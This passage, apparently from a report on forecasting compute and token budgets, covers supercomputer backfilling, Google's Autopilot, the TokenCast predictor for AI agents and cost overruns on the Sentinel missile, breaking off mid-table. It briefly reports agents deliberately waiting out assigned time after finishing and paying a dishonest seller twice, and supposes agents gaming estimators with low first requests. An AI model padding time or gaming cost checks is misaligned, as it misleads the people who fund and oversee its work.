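The scheduler needs these times to fill gaps in the schedule, a practice operators call "backfilling". Suppose a machine has 100 processors, and job A is using 60 and has requested four hours. Job B is next in the queue but needs all 100, so the scheduler reserves the whole machine for B when A's four hours end. Job C, behind B, needs 30 processors. If C has requested three hours, the scheduler can start it now without delaying B's reservation. If C's user has asked for five hours to be safe, C has to wait.

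A short request therefore helps a job start early, but one that is too short gets the job killed. Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, examined about 175,000 jobs on three machines to see which consideration influenced users' requests more. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and finished normally, the fraction of requested time used was spread almost evenly, so about half used less than half their time and about a quarter used less than a quarter. Between 4 and 13 percent of all jobs used almost exactly what they had requested, but the scheduler had killed nearly all of those at the limit.

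Much of this overestimation may come from ignorance rather than deliberate padding. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) removed the threat of killing jobs that exceeded their estimates and offered users a reward for accuracy. About half the users gave a better estimate, but average inaccuracy fell only from 61 to 57 percent, according to Lee's dissertation, *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*. A larger reward might have achieved more, but most of the error seems to have come from users not knowing how long their jobs would take, which penalties for padding would not fix.

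Mu'alem and Feitelson also found, to their surprise, that schedulers often performed better when the requests were too long. Tsafrir (2010), in *Using Inaccurate Estimates Accurately*, explains why. Suppose a large job B is waiting for job A to finish, and the scheduler starts a short job C because C should end before A's requested time runs out. If A finishes early, after two hours, B could start then, but C is still running and delays B by another hour. Inflated requests therefore let short jobs run before the large job at the front of the queue, which reduces the average wait but delays the large job. A scheduler can instead favor short jobs explicitly, which works better with accurate times.

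### Predicting from a user's last two jobs

Mu'alem and Feitelson tried replacing users' requests with predictions based on earlier runs of the same program. They added a margin of one and a half standard deviations to the average, but 19 percent of 62,630 jobs would still have exceeded this limit and been killed. They concluded that the approach was not feasible.

Schedulers had used the runtime a user requested as both a forecast and a limit. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2007), in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, separated the two. Their scheduler kept the requested runtime as the limit but planned with the average runtime of that user's last two finished jobs. If those jobs took 40 and 60 minutes and the user now requests three hours, the scheduler plans for 50 minutes but kills the job only after three hours. If the job is still running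 at 50 minutes, the scheduler changes its plan to three hours.

Without that correction, the scheduler treats the job's processors as about to become free, reserves them for the next job in the queue and stops filling gaps. In simulations without the correction, predictions were up to twice as accurate as users' requests, but scheduling performance was up to ten times worse.

The corrected version did much better when Tsafrir and colleagues simulated it on the logs of four machines. They measured accuracy by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual times by the larger, so a prediction of half or double the actual time scores 50 percent.

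| Machine | Accuracy of users' requests | Accuracy of predictions | Change in average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 128 processors | 32% | 60% | −10% |
| Cornell | 39% | 62% | −26% |
| Royal Institute of Technology, Sweden | 47% | 60% | −16% |
| San Diego, 1,152 processors | 31% | 61% | −21% |

When the scheduler also filled gaps with the shortest predicted jobs first, waits fell by an average of 23 percent, with a range of 10 to 33 percent. Perfect knowledge of every run time would have cut them by 22 percent on average, although it would have helped much more on the busiest machine. A crude prediction can evidently be good enough for planning. With a close variant of the predictor, the average gap between a job's reserved and actual start also fell by about a third, making promised start times more dependable on average. The share of jobs that started late rose from at most 1.5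 percent to between 1.3 and 3.8 percent, but their average delay was shorter.

Tsafrir and colleagues tested 8,640 versions of their method and concluded that using recent jobs mattered more than finding similar ones. A user's latest jobs were often runs of the same program, so this result does not necessarily contradict the careful matching in reference-class forecasting. Part of the difference also came from how often each rule could make a prediction. A rule that required the last two jobs to have the same requested time as the new one made predictions for only 39 to 70 percent of jobs and used the user's request for the rest. Without that requirement, it made predictions for 84 to 90 percent.

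### Supercomputers in 2026

*SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) reports that most supercomputer schedulers still have only the user's figure when a job arrives. The paper's system would recommend a new limit. A predictor whose errors are balanced will be too low for nearly half of all jobs, however accurate it is, so the system adds a safety buffer to each prediction. The buffer depends on how far past jobs exceeded their predictions and on the user's record. For a user with few past jobs, it stays close to the average across all users.

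Jobs without enough history keep the user's requested limit. On Theta, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory, these were 62,746 of 430,223 jobs, or about 15 percent. Xu and colleagues report that the buffer greatly reduced the number of limits set too low on all five sets of logs they tested. But in their records, a job that reached its limit counts as having needed exactly that long. As with the capped repairs described earlier, this makes the longest jobs seem to need less time than they did.

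Other recent papers also give reasons to keep the request. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) warns that operators may not accept predictions as direct replacements for users' requests, because predictions are sometimes wrong and workloads change. It proposes capping how much the user's request is reduced and treating unfamiliar jobs separately. *TARE* (2026) finds that users' estimates are especially valuable for the jobs that use the most resources.

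An AI agent's request may likewise contain real information about an unusually large job, but an estimator that used the request as an input would no longer be independent.

### Google's Autopilot

Google's internal cloud mostly runs services that stay up for months, such as file storage. Each service consists of many copies of a program, which Google calls tasks, and each task has limits on processor time and memory. A task that exceeds its processor limit may slow down, while one that exceeds its memory limit may be killed.

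Google charges its teams for the resources they reserve, even if they do not use them, and counts reservations against a quota. Teams still asked for far too much. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen et al., 2020) explains that running out of resources usually costs a team much more than it would save by asking for less. Charging AI agents for unused tokens might have a similarly limited effect.

Autopilot sets the limits from recent use. Its simpler version follows a moving-window rule:

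1. It summarizes each task's use every five minutes, recording the peak for memory.
2. It chooses a statistic that suits the service. A service that can't tolerate memory failures gets its recent maximum, while a more tolerant one gets a percentile. In the percentiles, a memory measurement loses half its weight every 48 hours.
3. It adds a margin of 10 to 15 percent, or less for large limits.
4. It applies the highest figure it has calculated in the past hour, so that a limit can rise quickly but falls slowly.

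Suppose a service usually needs 6 gigabytes of memory per task, recently peaked at 10, and can't tolerate failures. Autopilot will set the service's limit at 11 to 11.5 gigabytes, even if its owners asked for 20. Autopilot's machine-learning version tests many combinations of margin and weighting on each service's past use, then picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for limits that were too low, too high or changed too often.

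Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 services of each kind over a month. The system kills any task that exceeds a "hard" memory limit, but it kills a task that exceeds a "soft" limit only if the whole machine is running short of memory.

| How the limit was set | Average share of memory unused | Memory failures per task per day | Days without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 98.7% |
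| By people, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 97.5% |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | 0.002 | over 99.5% |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | over 99.5% |

Autopilot reduced waste and failures. The machine-learning version wasted the least memory but had more than six times as many failures per task as the moving-window version. Google accepts these failures because the remaining copies of a service can usually take over the work of one that fails.

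The services were not randomly assigned, and some may have kept manual limits because Autopilot handled them badly, so Rzadca and colleagues also followed 500 services that switched to Autopilot. The average unused share of memory fell from 75 percent in the month before the switch to 20 percent in the month after, while the number of days on which a service had a memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Almost all of these services also moved from hard to soft limits when they switched, which probably explains some of the drop in failures but less easily explains the drop in unused memory.

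Some of the improvement came from frequent updates. People changed the limits on 10,000 manually managed services 334 times in a month, while Autopilot made changes a few hundred times as often. An estimator for AI agents could also revise its figure during a run.

Similar methods are also used outside Google. Rzadca and colleagues write that their moving window directly inspired a feature in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. Xano sells a Kubernetes tool that recalculates each program's processor and memory requests every five minutes and applies the new values without a restart.

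### Separate the plan from the stopping limit

The supercomputer and cloud systems both benefit from planning with one figure and stopping jobs at another, usually higher one. If a ten-hour job needs ten more minutes when the scheduler kills it, the user may lose all ten hours of work. A limit that is ten minutes too long does very little harm, especially if the scheduler doesn't use it to plan.

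*Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that predicts each machine's peak total use and gives the machine more work than its tasks' combined limits would allow. The system increased usable processor capacity by 10 to 16 percent.

The 20 software repairs described earlier show how this could work for AI agents. If the company stopped runs at the P50 of 1 million tokens, it would lose 6 of its 15 successful repairs. With a limit of 2 million, it would lose only one but use 7.1 million more tokens in total, or about 1.4 million for each of the five repairs saved. Removing the limit would use another 8.8 million tokens and save just one more repair. The company could therefore stop runs at 2 million tokens but budget for 1.15 million per run, the average with that limit in place.

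Stopping an agent too early is less harmful if it can resume. In simulations for Lee's dissertation, letting the scheduler interrupt jobs and restart them from saved progress improved its performance by 16 percent, even after counting the overhead of restarting. A harness could similarly save an agent's files and history when the agent reaches its limit, then let the grantor decide whether to continue.

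### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

These systems work well largely because the jobs recur. Supercomputer users sometimes run the same program hundreds of times in a row, and Google's services run continuously. Fixed software bugs rarely come back, so an estimator for coding agents has to rely on similar past jobs instead of repeats of the same job.

The systems are weakest on new jobs. Autopilot left much more memory unused for services in their first day than for established services. Tasks also failed more often in the first-day services that ran for longer than an hour and a half. When SafeWall lacks history for a job, it uses the request. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid killing jobs, but it provides no check on an agent that asks for too much.

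Most of these users also had no reason to study the predictor. Tsafrir and colleagues replayed logs from machines that did not use their predictions, so nobody in those logs was trying to influence the predictions. On a machine that did use them, a user could submit two very short jobs to make the next job look short and move it forward in the queue.

An ordinary program does not change its behavior to get a higher limit next time, but its resource use can still creep upward. Rzadca and colleagues mention that, by default, Java programs are slow to release memory they no longer need. An AI agent has far more freedom over what it uses, because it can read more files, repeat tests or reason for longer. Even if it isn't trying to inflate its usage history, a generous limit may lead it to do more of all three. The estimator would then count the extra work as part of what such jobs need.

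## Predicting what an AI agent's task will cost

An agent's token use depends heavily on how many times it calls the model, and nobody knows that number when the request arrives. The harness sends the whole history again at every call, so each call costs more than the one before. Suppose the first call has an input of L tokens and every call adds g tokens to the history. For n calls:

total input = nL + g × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

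The first term is the number of input tokens used to send the opening material n times, and the second is the number used to re-read everything added since. If L is 10,000 and g is 2,000, 30 calls use 1.17 million input tokens and 60 calls use 4.14 million, about 3.5 times as many.

A small error in the predicted number of calls causes a larger error in the predicted input. If the agent makes 33 calls instead of 30, which is 10 percent more, its input rises by 18 percent. Input also depends on when the agent opens files. If it opens a 20,000-token file at the third of 30 calls, the harness sends that file with the 27 calls that follow, which adds 540,000 tokens. Opening the file at the 28th call adds only 40,000.

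The bill rises less steeply than the token count because providers charge less for text the model has already processed. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's prices as $1.25 per million new input tokens and 12.5 cents per million repeated ones. If the discount always applies, the input costs about 22 cents for 30 calls and about 66 cents for 60, so doubling the calls still triples the cost. In their detailed study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated input was the largest expense in every phase of the work, despite the discount.

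The formula leaves out output tokens and assumes that the history grows steadily. In practice, the history's length jumps when the agent opens a new file or runs a test that prints a long log. Some harnesses also shorten long histories, which slows the growth.

### How much the cost of one task varies

Bai and colleagues ran each of their eight models four times on each of the 500 bugs. One run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same bug. On average, the longest of the four runs, measured in tokens, used about twice as many as the shortest.

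Even a twofold gap limits how accurate any estimate made before the run can be. If token use follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed costs, an estimator given the exact typical token use for each bug would still be off by about a quarter, on average, for a single run.

The differences between bugs are larger. The bug that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, and token use also varied more from run to run for bugs that used more tokens. An estimator therefore needs wider ranges for jobs it expects to use many tokens.

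The experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use. The Kendall correlation between them was 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

The choice of model predicts cost more reliably, because the gaps between models persist on both easy and hard bugs and the grantor knows the model in advance. With the more expensive models, about half of all file views and edits repeated an earlier action on the same file.

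### The forecast an outside estimator has to beat

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to predict its own token use. The agent could explore the repository and run the existing tests, but it had to return an estimate instead of a repair. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Even the best forecasts therefore accounted for only about 15 percent (0.39 squared) of the variation in token use between bugs.

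The models underestimated input tokens the most. An agent that left out the tokens used to re-read its own history would make this mistake, although the study did not test that explanation. The prompt included a worked example totaling about 1.27 million tokens. Without it, the forecasts were even lower, and Sonnet 4.5's correlation for output tokens fell to 0.12.

These forecasts also cost money. GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many tokens on its forecast as on the repair, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many on the forecast as on the repair.

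An agent's own forecast sets a minimum standard for outside programs, though it can't serve as an independent check on the agent's request. The agent can look inside the repository, and in these experiments it had no reason to mislead anyone. An outside program that predicts as accurately as the agent, without the agent's cooperation, is already useful.

### How TokenCast works

TokenCast, the predictor Ouyang and colleagues published in September 2026, comes close to this kind of outside program. It learns from records of finished runs and does not call a language model.

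Before a run starts, TokenCast uses the wording of the task, the length of the first request and a difficulty label if there is one. After each call it adds the tokens used so far, recent trends in use, the results of tests and other tool actions, and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. It also uses the agent's to-do list, one of several inputs that the agent writes itself.

TokenCast uses decision trees to turn these inputs into a number. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the last input exceeded 20,000 tokens or whether the last test failed, and gives a prediction for each resulting group. TokenCast uses LightGBM, a standard program that builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

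Ouyang and colleagues compared LightGBM with other forecasting methods on GPT-5.4's software repairs. They scored two kinds of forecast for whole tasks and two for single calls. For each kind, they divided a method's error by the error of predicting the median of past runs, then averaged the four ratios. LightGBM scored 0.69, while a nearest-neighbor method scored 0.97, barely better than predicting the median. Matching on similarity may therefore add little unless the estimator can learn which features matter.

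TokenCast also has a distinctive way of counting re-read text. It describes any stretch of a run by its number of calls, the growth in the history, and a residual. The residual is the stretch's cost minus the starting length times the number of calls. The table splits the earlier 30-call example after the tenth call, counting only input tokens.

| Part of the run | Starting length | Calls | Growth | Residual | Total |
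|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 calls | 10,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 190,000 |
| Next 20 calls | 30,000 | 20 | 40,000 | 380,000 | 980,000 |
| All 30 calls | 10,000 | 30 | 60,000 | 870,000 | 1,170,000 |

The calls and the growth add up, but the two residuals come to only 470,000. The missing 400,000 tokens are the 20,000 that the first ten calls added to the history, re-read in each of the next 20 calls. The rule for combining two stretches is:

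combined residual = first residual + second residual + (calls in second × growth in first)

Once the first ten calls are complete, the estimator can measure their growth and calculate the exact cost of carrying the existing history. It still has to predict how many calls remain and how much they will add.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a run that used most of its tokens re-reading earlier context. Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document in its first call but could not save the answer because a file with that name already existed. Resolving this took five more calls, each re-reading about 130,000 tokens. The run used 787,465 tokens, 83 percent of them after the agent had written its answer. TokenCast's forecast rose from 526,000 tokens at the start to 835,000 after the failed save.

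TokenCast also predicts the total directly, without splitting the run. The direct prediction was more accurate before the run, and the prediction based on splitting the run was more accurate after calls had completed, so another model combines the two.

TokenCast trains separate trees to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles, which form a range for each task, then adjusts the ranges by checking them against tasks it did not train on. Suppose 20 of 100 such tasks fall outside their ranges, ten of them by more than 50,000 tokens. Moving both ends of every range outward by 50,000 tokens leaves only those ten outside, so the ranges cover 90 percent of the tasks. This works for new tasks only if they resemble the ones used for the adjustment.

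### Accuracy before and during a run

Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 traces from six models and two harnesses. The traces cover only 240 tasks, because the agents ran each task many times, and 144 of those tasks involve software bugs. The researchers tested TokenCast only on tasks outside its training data. They turned off the harness features that shorten long histories, so TokenCast's accuracy may differ when those features are on.

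The table gives the average errors for GPT-5.4 on the software bugs. Each percentage is the error as a share of the average number of tokens to be predicted, which was 475,600 before the run and 286,300 for the tokens remaining after a completed call.

| Forecast | Before the run | Remaining tokens, after completed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 (38%) | 130,000 (45%) |
| The agent's own | 152,000 (32%) | 126,000 (44%) |
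| TokenCast | 144,000 (30%) | 80,000 (28%) |

Before the run, TokenCast's advantage over the agent is small and inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and task type, covering every model on four types of task. TokenCast's first forecast was more accurate than the agent's own in 11 combinations and less accurate in 13, and their average errors were within about 1 percent of each other. TokenCast's forecast was more accurate than the median of past runs in all 24, by about 20 percent on average.

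The comparison also included three programs designed to predict the length of a single response, which the researchers adapted to whole tasks. TokenCast's predictions before the run were on average 2.2 percent worse than those of the best alternative in each combination. This is a harsh standard, because nobody would know in advance which of the four alternatives would be best.

An estimator's accuracy also depends on the type of task. For GPT-5.4, TokenCast's first forecast was off by an average of 16 percent on exam-style questions and 64 percent on questions that required searching. The number of searches is hard to predict, and each result makes later calls longer. The average error on long-document questions was only 4 percent, but in the long-document run described above, which used a different model, the first forecast was a third too low.

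In predictions made after calls complete, TokenCast's error was on average 27.8 percent lower than the best alternative's, and it was lower in every combination. For GPT-5.4's software repairs, the error fell from 144,000 tokens to 80,000, mainly because fewer tokens were left to predict, and it hardly changed as a share of those remaining tokens. The grantor still benefits, because the tokens already used are known exactly and an error of 80,000 is only about 17 percent of the average total.

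Agents' own estimates improve less reliably during a run. Lin and colleagues asked agents after each turn whether they could still finish within budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro's later answers were much better than its first ones on a puzzle game, but Qwen3-235B's were worse on software repairs. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

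Other predictors work on jobs whose steps are known in advance. Ouyang and colleagues mention Chimera, which predicts a workflow's remaining output, and Pythia, which infers a workflow's likely path from past traces. A fixed workflow removes much of the uncertainty about the number of calls, so a company that runs the same five-step job every night can forecast its costs more easily than one whose agents choose their own next steps.

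### What the ranges cover

On tasks that the agents ran repeatedly, TokenCast's ranges were meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes.

| | Before the run | After completed calls |
|---|---|---|
| TokenCast: outcomes inside the range | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| TokenCast: average width in tokens | 752,500 | 379,100 |
| The agent's own: outcomes inside the range | 52.7% | 77.0% |
| The agent's own: average width in tokens | 354,300 | 232,000 |

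TokenCast's coverage is much better, partly because the ranges it gives before the run are about twice as wide as the agent's. Width doesn't explain the whole lead, because TokenCast also did better on a score that penalizes wide ranges. Ouyang and colleagues calculated this score by adding the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, so lower is better. TokenCast's score before the run was less than half the agent's. The comparison still favors TokenCast, because the researchers adjusted its ranges using past outcomes but didn't adjust the agent's ranges.

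A grantor should be careful with the upper limit of the first range, which is meant to be the P95, because 18 percent of outcomes fell outside the range instead of the expected 10 percent. The upper limit was about a P91 if the misses were split evenly between the two ends, and a P82 if they were all at the top.

### Stopping runs that will not fit the budget

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could save tokens. They replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 repairs under seven budgets, from 174,000 to 604,000 tokens. One policy stopped a run when it reached the budget, and the other stopped it as soon as the tokens used plus the predicted remainder exceeded the budget. The researchers chose how cautious the prediction should be so that as many runs would finish under the second policy as under the first.

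| Budget (tokens) | Runs that finished | Tokens per run, fixed cap | Tokens per run, with forecasts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 34.6% |
| 277,000 | 60% | 210,400 | 165,000 | 21.6% |
| 604,000 | 90% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 7.8% |

The average saving over the seven budgets was 21.3 percent. It comes from stopping runs that would later have hit the cap, so it is largest when the cap is tight. A company whose budgets let nine runs in ten finish would save much less.

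A run counted as complete if it reached its recorded end, whether or not the repair worked, and GPT-5.4 fixed only about 40 percent of these bugs in the full set of traces. The replay therefore does not show how many successful repairs each policy would have kept. It also does not show what an agent would do if it knew that a forecast could end its run.

In the replay, asking the agent for a new forecast after every call used an average of 166,000 tokens per run and cost more than it saved at every budget. TokenCast's forecasts are far less expensive, taking about 33 milliseconds of computing for a whole run.

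Lin and colleagues stopped a run whenever the agent itself declared the task impossible. This cut token use in failed runs by 28 to 64 percent and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Their test is more useful than the replay because it counted successes. An outside estimator would need the same kind of test before a company let it end runs.

### Working time

Time needs its own estimate because agents' errors about time go in the opposite direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed separate runs with no time limit. The error factor in the table is the typical ratio between the forecast and the actual time, whether the forecast was too long or too short.

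| Agent | Error factor | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found larger errors on tasks for agents, with time forecasts five to ten times too high. Models may overestimate because they learn how long work takes from text by people, who work more slowly. A company that raises all of its agents' forecasts to correct for underestimated token use would make the time forecasts worse.

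An outside estimator can learn working times from the harness's records, but it should leave out runs in which somebody told the agent how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents such instructions in a separate experiment. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, but its score improved on only 23 percent of tasks. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately waited out the remaining time. Records of those runs reflect the time the agent was given rather than the time it needed. Fable 5.1 worked only about twice as long when asked for 16 times as long.

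### Money spent on outside services

Some agents also buy things, such as market data. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, add the two kinds of cost together:

total cost = payments to outside sellers + (tokens × price per token)

Researchers at BlockRun used the company's gateway to give 12 models 76 financial research questions and let them pay for data. Tokens made up between 58 and nearly 100 percent of the total cost. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than 1 cent per question on data and $2.20 on tokens. When purchases are this cheap, an estimator that predicts token use well also predicts total cost well. The study measured what agents spent and did not test forecasts.

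Expensive data could reverse these proportions. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* that one call to a premium data service can use up most of a budget, and that prices and available services change. Because past dollar totals go out of date whenever prices change, an estimator should predict quantities, such as four data sheets and 200,000 tokens, and multiply them by current prices.

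An agent's purchases can be very predictable when the job is well defined. When Chen and colleagues asked for the combined market value of two companies, all 12 models bought the same four items for 3 cents. Dishonest sellers made spending less predictable. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A will-cost estimate for Sonnet would have to include those second payments, while a should-cost estimate would leave them out.

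Lin and colleagues tested forecasts of larger business costs in a simulated warehouse that agents managed for 24 weeks. The agents' ranges for the remaining cost, time and storage contained the actual figure only 17 to 50 percent of the time. A small language model trained to estimate the dollar cost gave ranges that contained the actual cost 78.5 percent of the time, with a median error of 16 percent. The same training method produced no accurate ranges for software repairs.

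Simple extrapolation often predicted the warehouse's dollar costs about as well as the agents did. If an agent has spent $40,000 after 4 of 12 turns, extrapolation predicts another $80,000. This works because spending per turn is fairly steady and the number of turns is known in advance. Token use per call is not steady, and the number of calls is not known in advance. In the 30-call example, the first ten calls use 190,000 tokens, so extrapolation predicts a total of 570,000, less than half the actual 1.17 million.

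### A small first grant and a new estimate at each stage

An estimator is least accurate when the agent makes its request, so the grantor should approve a small first grant, let the agent start work, and get a new estimate before approving more.

The 20 past repairs in the reference-class example show how much the grantor can learn just from knowing that a run is still going.

| Tokens used so far | Runs still going | Of these, eventually fixed | P50 of total | P80 of total |
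|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 0.5 million | 15 | 11 | 1.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 1 million | 10 | 6 | 1.8 million | 2.9 million |
| 2 million | 4 | 1 | 2.9 million | 7.5 million |

At the start, a request for 3 million tokens is well above the P80. For a run that has already used 2 million, 3 million is close to the P50, but only one of the four repairs that got that far succeeded. The grantor can wait for this evidence before deciding on the third million, and 16 of the 20 repairs end before that decision is needed. Four runs are too few to set a rule, but a company with thousands of records could fill in the same table reliably.

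Evidence from the run makes the new estimates more accurate. In one GPT-5.4 repair that Ouyang and colleagues describe, TokenCast first forecast 194,600 tokens. At the 14th call, the agent could not reproduce the bug because a software library had dropped a feature, and the forecast rose to 281,700. By the next call, the agent had found a workaround and passed its checks, and the forecast fell to 252,400. The run used 243,400. A grantor who had capped the run at the first forecast would have stopped it after the agent had a working repair but before it submitted the repair.

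The first grant should cover enough work for the agent to find out what the job involves. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues divided into phases, setup and exploration took about 40 percent of the rounds. These early rounds use a smaller share of the tokens because the history is still short. In the 30-call example, the first 12 calls use about 250,000 tokens, or 22 percent of the total. The true share may be higher, since exploration probably adds more text per call than later work does. Even so, the grantor can see what the agent found before most of the money is spent.

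Long pauses between stages can raise the cost, because providers discount previously processed text only for a limited time, sometimes as little as five minutes. If the grantor takes longer than that to decide, the provider charges full price for the entire history on the next call. A program should therefore make the routine decisions and leave only the unusual ones to people. The estimate costs little enough to update after every call, so a sudden jump in the forecast could also trigger the next decision early.

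The estimator needs records from similar work to be useful. On unfamiliar types of task, TokenCast did worse than the agents' own forecasts until it had some examples. The grantor should also keep the first full forecast and compare every later total with it. Otherwise ten grants of 500,000 tokens could each look reasonable while the job reaches 5 million, and an agent could get a large job approved by deliberately making a low first request.

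## Why estimates fail on novel tasks

An estimator that predicts from past jobs is reliable only when the new job resembles them. A job can be novel in four ways, each of which makes the estimate unreliable for a different reason.

| Kind of novelty | Example | Why the estimate fails |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of task | A company's first request to redesign a database | The records describe other work |
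| New agent | A new model fixing familiar kinds of bug | The records describe another agent's habits |
| Immature specification | "Move billing to the new system", before anyone has examined the old one | The work will turn out to be different from the description |
| Unknown method | A crash that nobody can reproduce | Nobody knows how many attempts it will take |

### A new kind of task

Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast on unfamiliar work using published records of agents in ten application areas. For each area, they trained TokenCast on the other nine and tested it on the one left out, then repeated the test after adding a few tasks from that area to the training data. The table shows TokenCast's average error divided by the average error of the agent's own forecasts, so a figure below 1 means TokenCast was more accurate.

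| Training tasks from the new area | Tokens in the call about to start | Tokens remaining after a completed call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

This helps with recurring work, since a busy company could collect 20 examples of a new kind of job within a day. A one-off job has no such examples, so the grantor has to choose between a less accurate independent estimate and a more accurate one from the agent requesting the money.

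Both columns cover runs already under way. Before runs started, TokenCast's forecasts were only about as accurate as the agents' own, even on familiar kinds of work, so its estimate for a first request in a new area would probably be less accurate than theirs.

Estimates lose much less accuracy when a task is longer than those in the training data but of a familiar kind. Ouyang and colleagues sorted software repairs into five bands by number of calls, trained TokenCast on the four shorter bands and tested it on the longest. The error in its pre-run estimates was 7.8 percent higher than when they split the repairs at random, but still 12.4 percent lower than the error in the agents' own estimates.

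When no past job closely resembles a new one, the estimate depends heavily on which loosely similar jobs the estimator uses. Cantarelli and colleagues cite earlier studies that found average cost overruns of 40 percent for railways, 96 percent for dams and 157 percent for Olympic Games. For a new kind of project with a base estimate of £100 million, an estimator would forecast an average cost of £140 million by comparing it with railways and £257 million by comparing it with the Olympics.

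### A new agent

Ouyang and colleagues also left out each of their six models in turn and trained TokenCast on the other five. Its error in predicting the left-out model's tokens for the next call was 1.02 times that of a simple historical median. With 10 tasks from the left-out model, the ratio was 0.96, and with 20 it was 0.95.

The 1.02 is better than it looks, because the median came from the new model's own past runs, which nobody has on the day a model is released. But the improvement is small. TokenCast needed more than 20 tasks from the new model before it beat the median at predicting the remaining output tokens in a run.

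Old records from other models are still worth keeping. When TokenCast had only 3 to 10 tasks from the new model, it was more accurate if it also used those records.

Changing the harness can worsen estimates as much as changing the model. On software repairs with a harness called OpenHands, TokenCast's estimates before the run had 17 percent less error than using the median if it had trained on that harness, but 4 percent more if it had trained on a different one. Switching off GPT-5.4's reasoning mattered less. Median use fell from 273,000 tokens to 238,000, but TokenCast's average error for the remaining tokens was 82,000 whether it had trained on the old setting or the new one. An estimator's owner therefore has to test whether records of earlier runs are still useful after each change.

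Models are also changing quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models of six months ago could handle tasks about a third as long as today's can, and those of a year ago about a tenth as long.

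Token costs may not change by the same factor. A stronger model may fix a bug in fewer calls, or it may keep working on one that its predecessor would have abandoned. People also give stronger models harder jobs, so "crash repair" may refer to harder bugs this year than last. The high percentiles are especially likely to change. In the earlier list of 20 repairs, four of the five most expensive runs were failures, and a new model might fix those bugs cheaply.

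A company's records go out of date all at once when it changes models. If an agent repairs eight crashes a month and the company replaces its model every three months, the estimator never has records of more than 24 repairs by the current model. That is enough for a rough P80, but well short of the 59 needed for a P95.

The company could shorten the gap by running each new model on 20 old jobs. If the new model typically used 0.7 times as many tokens, the estimator could multiply the older records by 0.7 until newer ones replaced them. For jobs like the 20 repairs, this would take 20 to 30 million tokens, so it makes sense only for kinds of work the company does often.

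### An immature specification

The US Air Force is developing a nuclear missile called Sentinel to replace the Minuteman III, which stands in 450 silos across the western United States. In September 2020, the Pentagon approved it for full development. The Air Force had estimated that acquiring it would cost $93.1 billion. CAPE, the Pentagon's independent cost office, estimated the cost at $95.8 billion, about 3 percent more, according to an official summary reprinted by Korda and Knight-Boyle (2025) in *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle*.

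Officials adopted CAPE's figure as the baseline. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) LGM-35A Sentinel* (2022) lists the baseline as $77.7 billion in 2020 dollars, or $118 million per missile. This unit cost matches CAPE's, while the Air Force estimated $114.5 million per missile for the same number of missiles.

In July 2024, CAPE estimated that the Sentinel program would cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than its own earlier estimate, according to DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*. Both estimates are in 2020 dollars. The $95.8 billion figure includes expected inflation, so comparing it with $140.9 billion would understate the increase as 47 percent. The new estimate also assumed simpler launch facilities than the original plan, which would have cost $160 billion, according to Liang (2024), *Overbudget ICBM Program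 Survives Review*.

The growth first appeared in the Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR) LGM-35A Sentinel* (2023), before CAPE's new estimate.

| $ billion, 2020 prices | Baseline, 2020 | Estimate, December 2023 | Increase |
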